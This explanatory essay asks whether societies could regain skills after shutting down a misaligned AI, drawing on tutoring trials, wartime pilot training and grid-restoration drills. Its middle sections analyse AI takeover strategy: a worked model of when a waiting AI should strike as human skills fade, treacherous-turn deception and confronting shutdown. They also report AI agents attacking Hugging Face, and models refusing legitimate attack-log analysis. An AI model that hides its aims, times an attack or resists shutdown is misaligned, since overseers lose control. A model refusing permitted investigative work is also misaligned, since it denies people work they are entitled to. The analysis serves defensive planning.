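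The AI shutdown bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to the House's official record. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies its sponsors as Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Moran had already proposed a separate bill in June to make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The shutdown bill was still a proposal in early September, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says no existing law guarantees that AI companies can shut their systems down.

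Less of the bill deals with what happens to the users. TechRepublic notes that the bill raises concerns about whether businesses that rely on these models could keep operating. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. But the bill does not require organisations that use AI to keep people who can work without it. A hospital could receive notice that its scan-reading AI was about to be switched off and have no doctor on duty who could read the scans.

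## What changes if a misaligned AI chooses the timing?

A government that orders a shutdown can wait until the hospital has found a doctor who can read scans. A misaligned AI that wanted to take control would have no reason to wait, and might prefer a night when the hospital had no such doctor. Unlike a pandemic or a software fault, the AI can take people's readiness into account when it chooses the timing.

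### How an opponent differs from an accident

Suppose that on 95% of days, a water company has someone on duty who can run the plant by hand. A random fault has a 1 in 20 chance of happening on a day when it doesn't. A misaligned AI that knows the rota can always choose one of those days, so the company's safety depends on how well it could cope on them.

Skill decay creates the same problem over years. In the invented profession whose beginners stopped learning, the average time to learn or relearn the job rose every decade. An accident could happen at any time during those decades, but a misaligned AI would gain by waiting.

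An opponent could also choose an attack that would be over before people could retrain, so that relearning took longer than the critical lag. Or it could keep the harm too small to cause alarm. Step 4 of the reversibility argument assumes that people would notice the harm and want the work back. They would notice a blackout, but they might attribute a small rise in errors across thousands of organisations to bad luck.

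Finally, a misaligned AI could interfere with relearning. If it understood how people recover, it would have a reason to disrupt their access to teachers, records and communications, which an accident would disrupt only by chance.

### The treacherous turn

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and dangerously once it is strong. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, describes the most deliberate version, which he calls strategic betrayal. People who discover that an AI is misaligned will often shut it down or modify it, and either could prevent it from achieving its goals. A misaligned AI that understands this has a reason to pretend to share people's aims until they can no longer stop it.

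Evan Hubinger and colleagues had described something similar in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They say an AI "defects" when it stops doing the job it was trained for because it no longer needs to do it well to reach its own goal. They also discuss a scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which early defections might be catastrophic, for instance if the systems ran large-scale infrastructure, but people could probably still recover. As people came to rely more on automation to keep track of a complicated world, they would eventually be unable to recover from many systems failing at once. On this view, the reversibility argument could be correct today but wrong in twenty years, even if people still learned just as fast.

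The AI in Bostrom's scenario waits until it has grown stronger. If people are also losing their skills, it has a second reason to wait, because their decline could leave it strong enough to succeed even if it doesn't improve.

A waiting AI would also make its own good record misleading. By the usual rule for updating on evidence:

odds that the AI is trustworthy after a good year = odds before × P(good year if trustworthy) ÷ P(good year if misaligned)

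If a trustworthy AI always behaves well and a misaligned one would misbehave in half of all years, each good year doubles the odds that the AI is trustworthy. But if a misaligned AI would behave perfectly until it chose to act, ten good years would not change the odds, and by then people would probably have delegated far more to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success in aligning very capable AI could make governments, companies and the public complacent.

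Some people who work on alignment don't think of AI as a potential opponent. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) treats "takeover avoidance" as one of several competing meanings of "alignment", and links the view of AI as an opponent to the belief that future systems will be smarter than people.

### A model of waiting

An AI that waits gains as people's reserves of skill fade, but it risks being replaced or discovered in the meantime. The following model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. If the AI acts after t years:

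chance that the attempt succeeds = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

chance that the AI is still in place to make it = e^(−ht)

- τ is how slowly human reserves fade. After τ years, about 37% of them remain.
- h is the rate at which people replace or discover the AI. If h is 0.5 a year, they do so after two years on average.

The AI's overall chance is the product of the two. At first, waiting improves it, because skills are fading faster than the risk of discovery builds up. Later, waiting makes it worse. The product is largest at:

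best waiting time = τ × ln(1 + 1/(hτ))

An attempt made at that moment succeeds with probability 1/(1 + hτ). The table uses τ = 5 years.

| Rate of replacement or discovery, h | Average time until it happens | Best waiting time | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Overall chance at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 10 years | 5.5 years | 67% | 38% |
| 0.5 a year | 2 years | 1.7 years | 29% | 12% |
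| 1 a year | 1 year | 11 months | 17% | 7% |
| 2 a year | 6 months | 6 months | 9% | 4% |

Frequent replacement therefore forces a waiting AI to act early, while people can still do much of the work, so its attempt is more likely to fail. A failed attempt would also warn everyone else. Because the AI's chance of success depends only on h multiplied by τ, making people's skills last twice as long would reduce it as much as replacing the AI twice as often.

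Replacing an AI doesn't restore people's skills. Suppose people install a new AI after five years of delegation, and it is misaligned too. With h at 0.5, the best time for a misaligned AI to act was after 1.7 years, so the new one would do best to act immediately, with a 63% chance of success. Each later misaligned AI would face people less able to resist. Replacement helps if the new system is trustworthy, or if people use the changeover to practise the work.

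*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models a similar choice for a country that has found a secret weakness in a rival's computers. Using the weakness may reveal it, but the rival may fix it if the country waits. In the paper's simplest example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. If an unused weakness has a 10% chance of lasting until the next year, the country should use it at once, however low the stakes. If the weakness is sure to last, the country should wait until the stakes are 4 or higher.

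The paper applies the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm depended on four previously unknown software weaknesses, so it probably would not have stayed usable for long, and its makers apparently used it as soon as they could. One well-chosen case is weak support for a model, but it shows that people already face the trade-off between acting now and waiting in their own conflicts.

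More frequent shutdowns could also backfire. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that earns a reward r at each step and faces a probability p of being shut down. It can end that risk permanently by confronting people, at a one-off cost C. With γ as the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, confrontation pays on these assumptions if:

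r/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) > C

If γ is 0.99, raising the risk of shutdown from 0.1% to 1% a step increases the most reward the AI would give up to confront people from about 9 steps' worth to about 50. An AI that would otherwise have kept cooperating might then decide to fight. But this model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, whereas in the waiting model an early attempt usually fails. An AI that would lose a lot by failing might still prefer to cooperate, so the case for frequent replacement depends partly on people remaining able to defeat an early attempt.

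### German and Japanese pilots

In the waiting model, people lose skills only through lack of practice. In a long conflict, an opponent can also use up their experts and prevent them from training replacements. This happened to Germany and Japan with their pilots between 1942 and 1945. Their trainees had to learn much the same skill as American pilots, who trained safely at home, but their enemies could reach their aircraft, fuel and instructors.

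According to the historian Williamson Murray's *Strategy for Defeat* (1983), new German pilots flew at least as many training hours as British ones until late summer 1942. By the second half of 1943, they flew barely half as many training hours as their opponents. In the types of aircraft they would fly in combat, they had a third of the British hours and a fifth of the American.

The Luftwaffe, Germany's air force, had never built a transport fleet large enough for a major emergency. It had planned since 1939 to borrow aircraft and instructors from the flying schools. When Soviet forces surrounded a German army at Stalingrad in November 1942, the Luftwaffe stripped its training units of aircraft to supply the trapped troops. The airlift failed, and the Luftwaffe lost 495 aircraft, according to Murray's chapter *Attrition on the Periphery*. Murray considers the deaths of instrument-flying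 instructors particularly damaging.

The Luftwaffe still more than doubled the number of aircrew it trained, from 5,299 in 1942 to 12,164 in 1943, but did so by giving them fewer flying hours, according to *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness* (2021), an article on a personal history site. Fuel shortages later made this worse. Poorly trained pilots died sooner, so combat units needed replacements faster and the schools cut training again. In the first half of 1943, the fighter force lost as many aircraft to accidents and other non-combat causes as to the enemy. In March 1944, it lost nearly 22% of its pilots.

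The decline in pilot training was steeper in Japan. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), which drew on captured records and interviews with Japanese officers, Japanese army pilots at the start of the war had about 500 flying hours before they entered combat, and navy pilots had 650. Most of these experienced pilots were dead or out of action within eighteen months. After the defeats of 1942, Japan planned a much larger training programme, but this needed time, and the United States kept attacking. A growing shortage of aviation fuel also held up training. When Japan surrendered, its pilots averaged just over 100 hours, compared with 600 for American pilots.

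The table also includes yearly figures from two popular military history sites, StrategyPage (2007) for Japan from 1943 to 1945 and WW2 Weapons for Germany. These sites are less reliable than the Survey and Murray, but their figures show the same trend.

| Pilots and date | Flying hours before combat | Opponents' hours |
|---|---|---|
| German fighter pilots, early 1944 | About 160 | More than twice as many, British and American |
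| Japanese army and navy, start of the war | About 500 and 650 | No figure |
| Japanese trainees, 1943 | 500 | 500, US Navy |
| Japanese trainees, 1944 | 275 | 525, US Navy |
| Japanese trainees, 1945 | 90 | No figure |
| Japanese pilots on average, at the surrender | Just over 100 | 600, American |

Japan's flying personnel grew from about 12,000 to more than 35,000 during the war, so anyone counting them would have thought training was going well. But monthly aircraft losses rose from about 500 to over 2,000, and more than 60% of Japan's wartime aircraft losses happened outside combat. From October 1944, commanders turned to suicide attacks, partly because a pilot needed little skill to fly into a ship. Like the managers who divided up lens grinding, they had changed the job to suit people with little training, but with a terrible loss of life. About 19% of the 2,550 suicide missions flown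 by the end of the Okinawa campaign hit a ship or damaged one with a near miss.

German and Japanese leaders caused some of this themselves. Hitler could have let his army retreat from Stalingrad, and the Survey found that Japan took much less care than the United States to protect and replace its trained pilots. Both countries also had smaller aircraft industries than their enemies. Still, their choices show that an opponent can damage training without attacking schools, by causing emergencies bad enough that leaders send the instructors to deal with them. An AI crisis would put the same pressure on any small group of people who could still do a job unaided.

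The pilots' decline took two to three years, so it is a better guide to a long crisis than an acute one. In an acute crisis, an opponent might not need to interfere with training, because nobody would have time to finish it.

### Would an AI really wait?

A misaligned AI would probably exist alongside other AI systems, which might report it or help people resist if they had different aims and something to lose from its takeover. Even the prospect of a stronger rival would give the misaligned AI a reason to act early, as frequent replacement does.

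Rival AIs might be poor guards, though. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) tested whether AI models would deceive each other in simple games. In one game, every model chose to deceive rather than confess every time, unprompted. Models this willing to deceive one another would be hard to trust as guards, but they might also make unreliable conspirators. A short game reveals little about how they would act when the stakes were real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that well-aligned systems might not stay aligned if they had to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

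If a takeover required many systems to cooperate, the systems would also have to keep the plan secret. Suppose 100 systems take part and each has an independent 1% chance a year of giving the plan away. They would have a 37% chance of keeping the secret for one year and less than a 1% chance of keeping it for five. In the waiting model, this risk of exposure adds about 1 to h, which would shorten the best wait to under a year.

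That is a strong reason to doubt a long conspiracy, but its strength depends on the systems failing independently. Copies of one model might all keep the secret equally well. They might not need to communicate, since copies with the same aims could each judge that the time had come. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this kind of correlated failure. Leaving evidence doesn't guarantee discovery either. The agents of July 2026 left messages on OpenAI's systems for weeks before the company understood what they were doing.

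A treacherous turn could require a plan that lasts for years, and the evidence that present models make such long-range plans is weak. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looked inside Qwen-3 models, a family of openly available language models, for plans that they had not written down. Some models did plan ahead. For instance, they had already represented the next noun when they chose between "a" and "an". But even the largest model studied, with 14 billion parameters, rarely planned several tokens (words or parts of words) ahead.

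The same study found that larger models planned better, and suggested that reinforcement learning, which exposes a model to the consequences of its own poor plans, might encourage more planning. The leading models are much larger and have had a lot of this training, so the limits of a small Qwen model are only mildly reassuring. An AI might also be able to wait without a detailed plan, by concluding each time it considered acting that it was too early.

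Some researchers test behaviour instead. *SchemeArena* (2026) gives AI agents tasks with simulated tools and tests separately whether they scheme unprompted, whether they can scheme when given guidance, and whether their reasoning matches their actions. The separation is useful because an agent that schemes only when told to is much less worrying than one that does so unprompted. But the agents run on older models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scheming within one task is very different from waiting years for people to lose their skills. The 2025 and 2026 studies therefore support concern about short-term deception much better than they support the full scenario of strategic waiting.

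People can also act first, which is probably the best reason to doubt that waiting would work. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith calls it "correction" when people notice an AI seeking power and stop it. Some cases may be easy, as when a laboratory sees that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down. People also decide when to replace a system, and they can practise working without it on days it could not predict. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control.

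It also becomes harder for people to act first as they delegate more. A shutdown would do more harm, so they need stronger evidence before ordering one, and an AI that was waiting to act would give them very little.

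## Could older or trusted AI systems speed up relearning?

If one AI system went wrong, people would probably still have others. Developers release new models every few months, and copies of many earlier ones survive. Before a crisis, people could store some of these on computers with no outside connection, and later use them to teach the work that the newer system had been doing. The best candidates would be trusted models, usually older or weaker systems that people judge unlikely to be working against their users.

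Using older or trusted AI systems as teachers is a promising idea for defenders of the reversibility argument, because it could shorten relearning time. Many copies of one model can teach at once, so these systems might also ease the kind of instructor shortage that slowed the recovery of air traffic control after 1981.

Older models may teach about as well as new ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical review of earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, even though ChatGPT-4 reasons better than ChatGPT-3.5. The review suggests that the students' tasks rarely needed the newer model's extra ability. But a model can teach only what it can answer correctly. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people learning mathematics, predicts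 that AI tutors will work in subjects where the model scores highly on tests. A model that does well in school algebra may not do well on the switching procedures of one regional power grid.

### The Navy's Digital Tutor

The most striking evidence that a computer can speed up job training comes from the Digital Tutor, which predates today's chatbots. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built it to turn new Navy recruits into computer technicians in 16 weeks. In *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, Fletcher and Morrison (2014) compared 12 of its graduates with two other groups: 12 people who had just finished a 35-week classroom course, and 12 Navy technicians who had an average of 9.6 years' experience and a reputation for being especially capable.

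The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. Fletcher and Morrison call anything above 0.8 very large.

| Test | Tutor graduates against experienced technicians | Tutor graduates against 35-week graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 4.19 better | 7.98 better |
| Written knowledge | 3.11 better | 3.54 better |
| Interview with senior technicians | 1.07 better | 0.89 better |
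| Security | 0.97 worse, not statistically significant | About equal |

The recruits trained by the Digital Tutor solved about twice as many troubleshooting problems as the experienced technicians and did less harm to the systems. The direction of these differences deserves more weight than their exact size, because participants worked in teams of three and each figure compares four teams with four others. The recruits had also just spent four months on the full range of faults covered by the test, while the technicians had to rely mostly on what they had encountered at sea.

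A later 18-week version for 97 mostly unemployed military veterans also went well. Six months after graduating, all but one of those who had looked for computing work had found it. Their median salary was roughly that of an administrator with three to five years' experience.

Four months of tutoring could rival years of work partly because difficult faults are rare, and a technician might wait years to see some of them. The Digital Tutor's designers asked experts which problems they had learned the most from, then gave recruits similar problems one after another. Fletcher and Morrison cite an earlier Air Force system, Sherlock, in which 20 to 25 hours of training improved the diagnosis of rare faults about as much as four years on the job. People preparing to run essential services without AI would need this kind of practice, because emergencies are rare in everyday work.

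But the Digital Tutor needed experts to build it. DARPA auditioned specialists and chose 24 who were good at both the work and one-to-one teaching. They taught a whole course in person while the developers recorded them, and the developers then turned the recordings into software. A society that waited until nobody could do a job would have no one to record. The security result was probably weak because the main security expert was called away shortly after the course began and the substitutes taught much of that part by lecture. Development was also slow. Nearly three years passed between the first test of the human-taught recruits, in April 2009, and the test of the finished system.

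It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the computer. An earlier group of recruits, taught in person by experts, averaged 143.8 points on a written test, compared with 85.8 for technicians with an average of 7.2 years' experience. Recruits who later used the finished Digital Tutor averaged 157.8 on the same test, which was not significantly better than the first group. So most of the gain may have come from excellent one-to-one teaching, which the software then made available to far more people. Even with the software, Navy instructors led a two-hour study session each day and taught recruits to handle the hardware.

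### Trials with language models

Language models take much less work to set up as tutors, because they already contain some knowledge of most subjects. In the autumn of 2023, the Harvard physicist Gregory Kestin and his colleagues tested a ChatGPT-based tutor on fewer than 200 students. Each student learned one topic from the tutor in their dormitory and another in class, and short tests before and after each session measured what they learned. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor as in class, and in less time, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*.

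Because every student tried both methods, differences between students cannot easily explain the result. The comparison was also demanding, since students in Kestin's classes already solved problems together rather than listening to lectures. But the trial covered only two topics, surface tension and fluid flow, and tested students immediately. Kestin's team also gave the tutor correct solutions and supervised the sessions over Zoom. Kestin thinks the tutor is best at introducing new material, and he saw promising signs that it helped with basic homework problems but not advanced ones.

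*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team at Google and the teaching platform Eedi, compared AI with human tutors in a British trial that year. The 165 pupils were aged 13 to 15 and learning mathematics. When they got a question wrong, some received a written hint, some chatted with a human tutor, and some chatted with Google's LearnLM model while a human tutor checked each of its messages before it went out. On the first question of the next topic, pupils answered correctly 56.2% of the time after a hint, 60.7% after human tutoring and 66.2% after LearnLM.

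The advantage over human tutors could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 1.4 percentage points worse to 12.4 better. The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with almost no changes, and 82% of the tutors thought its most useful feature was letting them support several pupils at once. That could matter a great deal when instructors are scarce. If AI let each of the 1,000 instructors in the earlier example train eight people a year instead of four, the country could train 8,000 people instead of 4,000.

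People can also learn from an ordinary chatbot not adapted for teaching. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They had access to GPT-4o, which was already an old model by 2026, so the result is a little more evidence that a stored model could teach.

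All these trials taught people something new. None tested whether AI helps lapsed experts recover their skills, which is what a country would need most in the first months of a crisis. Contractor and Reyes cite a related finding by David Autor and colleagues that a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps people who already know a field well can learn from good examples that a beginner would merely copy.

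### Why answers can get in the way of learning

The best-known warning comes from a trial at a large high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly 1,000 pupils practise mathematics with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, with a version set up to give hints rather than solutions, or with no AI. All of them then took an exam without AI. PsyPost reports that the trial took place in about fifty classes, over four 90-minute sessions.

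| Group | Practice scores compared with no AI | Exam scores compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", getting the answers without doing the thinking that the practice was meant to teach. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

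The guided tutor's result is less alarming but perhaps more important here. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that the tutor did no measurable harm but produced no better exam results than ordinary practice. So even a well-designed tutor can fail to save time. Anyone who judged the pupils by their practice scores would have thought their ability had more than doubled. In a crisis, that mistake could put a water plant in the hands of people who can run it only with the tutor's help.

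The tutors that worked best made learners do most of the reasoning. The Digital Tutor rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint, and it asked recruits to explain why a repair had or hadn't worked. Kestin's team told their tutor to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students to try first. Contractor and Reyes found the same pattern among students who chose how to use an ordinary chatbot. Most asked it to explain things and still did better than the control group a week later. A few had it write their essays, and their advantage in essay quality was gone by then. But this second group probably had fewer than ten students, and they may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

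Effort matters as well as design. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem, let some of them use an AI assistant, and then gave everyone a follow-up task without AI. Heavy users of the assistant did well on the first task even with little effort, but they did substantially better on the second only if they had worked hard on the first.

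People can still learn from ready-made answers if they see what happens when they use them. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live chats. When the assistant went down, the agents who had used it kept some of their improvement. He suggests that they learned from customers' reactions, though the study did not test this.

In a crisis, people would want direct answers. Someone trying to restart a pump would want the tutor to say which valve to open, and it would be unreasonable for the tutor to reply with a question. Even in the British classrooms, pupils became frustrated when LearnLM kept asking them to explain themselves, and 44% of the human tutors' edits were to adjust the pace. Trainees would probably need separate time to learn, away from the emergency, and couldn't help deal with it during that time.

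### The part of training a tutor cannot speed up

A tutor speeds up only some of the training. If it can teach a share q of a course s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

new length ÷ old length = 1 − q + q/s

Computer engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster processor helps when it can do only part of a job. Suppose the tutor can teach half of a 24-month course four times as fast. That half shrinks from 12 months to 3, but the other half still takes 12, so the course lasts 15 months. The next table shows how long a 24-month course would take with other values.

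| Share a tutor can teach, q | Twice as fast | Four times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21 months | 19.5 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 15 months | 10.5 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 13.2 months | 7.8 months | 2.4 months |

A twofold speed-up is easier to defend than a fourfold one. The Digital Tutor's graduates beat people who had trained for 2.2 times as long, and Kestin's students learned a little over twice as much as the comparison group. Bastani and colleagues' guided tutor produced no detectable speed-up.

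If the tutor taught instantly, all the remaining time would be practice. Even then, it would have to teach at least 96% of the 24-month course to cut it to one month. Under American rules, a tutor could cover less than a tenth of the hours airline pilots need, even counting the hours they may spend in simulators.

The time saved can still be worthwhile in a slower crisis. In the earlier model with 1,000-fold headroom, a two-year course was quick enough only if damage took at least 73 days to double. Shortening the course to 15 months would lower that threshold to 46 days.

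One could argue that q is not fixed. Digital Tutor recruits practised on the Navy's real software, and staff could restart a system whenever a recruit broke it, so a computer could supervise much of the hands-on work. Simulators might make this possible for other jobs. Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, combined four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants and found AI tutors about as effective as expert surgeons. AI tutoring had a small advantage on one rating scale, but the evidence for it was weak and came mainly from one study with a high risk of bias.

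Another review, *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, includes a trial with 124 medical students that found no significant difference between AI and human teaching, and a smaller trial in which students did better with AI. So an AI tutor might well replace some of an expert's time in the early stages of practical training. The trials don't show that the students could operate safely on a patient, and Hanna and colleagues say their findings don't support replacing human instructors.

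Simulators also have to exist before the crisis. A country with good simulators of its own power grid could raise q considerably. Without them, it would have to build them first, perhaps using the engineers it needed to keep the grid running.

### Could people trust an older model?

An older model might share the fault that caused the crisis. Developers often reuse training data and methods from one model to the next, so a problem in a new model may already exist in a weaker form in the old one. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released both took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Switching from the unreleased model back to Sol would not have avoided the problem. But both models were running in the same test with their safeguards off, so the attack doesn't show that a fault carried over from one to the other. A much older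 model from a different company would be a better choice.

A good record is not enough reason to trust an older model, since a misaligned AI waiting for a chance to act would have one too. It is safer to rely on what the model cannot do. If it is too weak to plan a long deception and runs on a computer with no network connection, it can't join an attack or call on other systems, though it could still teach people the wrong thing.

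Even an honest AI tutor makes mistakes. The human tutors in the British trial found only five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 messages, or about one in 720. At that rate, a trainee who read 10,000 messages would see about 14 errors, and a beginner might not recognise any of them. A hostile tutor would be harder to detect, because it could teach nearly everything correctly and leave out one safety check.

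Suppose one message in 1,000 contains a dangerous falsehood. An expert would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one falsehood. At one message a minute, that would take 50 hours, which few experts could spare in a crisis.

Fixed lessons would be much easier to check than live conversation with an AI model. Experts could check a set of lessons against the manuals once, before any crisis, and thousands of people could then use it. Trainees could ask the model questions about the lessons, with a human instructor available when something seemed wrong. People should also store the model file's digital fingerprint so that they can tell whether anyone has altered the file, although a matching fingerprint would not show that the model was trustworthy in the first place.

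A stored model also goes out of date. If a water company changed its control software in 2031, a model from 2026 would have no information about the change unless someone had also stored the new manuals. Without them, the model might give operators a confident explanation of the old controls, which could be worse than no explanation.

### Having a model that runs when others don't

Most people use AI through a company's servers, and they might lose access in a crisis if the company suspends the model, the government orders a suspension, or the internet connection fails. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* attributes the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 to US export controls, which were unrelated to whether users could manage without the model.

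AI models may also refuse to help, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July attack. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse, and they first tried Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. The logs contained real attack commands, and the models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face says that using it let staff finish in hours what would usually take days, and kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

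The same refusals could block teaching, because people relearning how to defend a network, handle dangerous drugs or override a safety system would have to ask questions that sound alarming out of context. Hugging Face advises organisations to choose and vet a capable model before an incident and have it ready on their own infrastructure. That seems sensible for tutoring too, though organisations would also need chips, electricity and someone who knows how to run the model.

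Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a recent model, because it worked and was available, so it is a better example of an available model than of a trusted one. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out how odd it is that an American company relied on a Chinese model to respond to an attack by American models. Some governments would refuse to use a Chinese model in a national emergency. Running the model on its own machines protected Hugging Face's data but did not guarantee that the analysis was right. Its engineers could judge the analysis because they already understood their network.

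### Letting the older system do the work

Hugging Face had GLM-5.2 read attack logs rather than teach people to read them. In an acute crisis, this will often be the better use of an older system, because the response doesn't have to wait for people to relearn the skill.

In the invented town that switched off its AI, the fallback met 95% of the need for drinking water, stored supplies could cover the shortfall for 40 days, and operators needed 120 days to relearn the work. A tutor that taught half the training four times as fast would cut this to 75 days, and one that taught that half instantly would cut it to 60, but supplies would still run out first. If an older AI helped the town run the plant well enough to meet 98.5% of need, supplies would last 133 days, and the operators could finish relearning even without a tutor. If the AI also tutored them, meeting 97.5% of need would be enough.

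A model that runs a plant has to be more trustworthy than one that only teaches its operators. An operator can check a lesson against the manual before acting on it, but a bad command to a pump may do damage before anyone notices. Having the older model recommend each step and a person carry it out could reduce this risk, but that person must know enough to recognise a bad recommendation.

Relying on an older model would also restore the dependence that made the crisis dangerous. If the model runs the water plant tolerably well, the town will have less reason to take its operators off other urgent work and train them. Months later, the town's water could depend on a single old model that perhaps nobody maintains any more, and the operators would be further out of practice than when the town switched off the first AI.

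## How much skill would have to be kept ready in advance?

If the town had kept a skill reserve of operators who never stopped practising, it would not have had to rely on an old model for its water. Reserve operators can take the first shift, but under a plan to retrain, nobody can staff the control room until the first trainees qualify, which meant 120 days for the town's operators.

In the earlier model of growing damage, keeping a quarter of the staff ready greatly reduced the peak. A reserve also provides the first instructors. A shutdown does less harm when people can take over the work, so officials can order one on weaker evidence.

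### Simulator checks and downtime drills

Airlines probably have the most demanding system for maintaining rarely used skills. Under the standard American rules, a captain must pass a simulator check at least once a year and have had a check or simulator training within the past six months. Many airlines follow an approved alternative with its own schedule. A pilot who fails a check cannot carry passengers again until further training has corrected the problem.

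These checks work best for emergencies that pilots expect. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on events such as a stall or an engine failure at take-off. The pilots responded quickly and correctly when the events came up as they do in training, but their responses were worse and varied much more between pilots when the same events came as a surprise.

Pilots get less practice at flying by hand on ordinary flights than they could. FAA safety alerts in 2013 and 2017 encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

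Hospitals practise less. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must generally run two emergency exercises a year, but neither has to involve a computer failure. Federal guidance on electronic health records recommends at least one unannounced "downtime drill" a year, in which staff work without the records system. Ethan Larsen and colleagues (2018) studied 76 patient-safety reports about failures of these systems. In 46% of them, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff had not followed it. Staff are more likely to report a failure when something goes wrong during it, so the share across all failures is probably lower.

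Downtime drills also teach the wrong skills for a hospital that has delegated diagnosis to AI. Nurses and doctors learn to order tests and record treatment on paper. If AI has read every scan for ten years, doctors would need a different drill in which they read scans without it.

### Restoring a power grid by hand

Grid operators train for blackouts that most of them will never see. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires companies that run the transmission network to train their control-room operators every year in how to restore it. They must also have each blackstart unit, a generator that can start without power from the grid, tested at least once every three years. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* requires each reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide region, to run two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year.

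Field staff get much less training. Those who would have unusual switching tasks during a restoration must have at least two hours every two years, which is about 0.05% of a full-time job.

The hardest case is a blackout in which the grid's control software has failed too. FERC (2017), the federal energy regulator, worked with NERC to study how eight grid organisations would cope. All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, because staff could operate substation equipment on site and report readings by voice. The generators they would start first do not depend on the software. But the work would take longer and require more people, and some organisations would need to use staff who normally maintain or build power lines. One organisation had learned from a training exercise that these staff needed regular refreshers.

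FERC recommended that everyone responsible for restoring the grid should practise doing it without the software. The study is encouraging, but its staff chose organisations they considered competent. They also relied on documents and discussions, without requiring anyone to restore a dead grid by hand.

### How the US Navy brought back the sextant

The US Navy let its reserve of skill in celestial navigation lapse and then began to rebuild it. Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant. Satellite navigation (GPS) made this seem unnecessary, and the Navy ended all fleet training in it in 2006, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011 and was still rebuilding the programme for enlisted sailors in 2015. The Los Angeles Times (2015) attributes the Naval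 Academy's decision to resume lessons that year to the growing threat of cyberattacks.

Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation* (2015) describes the Naval Academy's new lessons as three hours of classroom teaching within an existing navigation course. Nearly 600 students also encounter the method on summer training cruises. But according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, three hours would probably not enable them to plot a course by the stars straight away, and one estimate is that learning to use a sextant in practice could take a year of classes. Three hours may help officers relearn the method later, but a ship that suddenly lost GPS would need someone who had practised much more.

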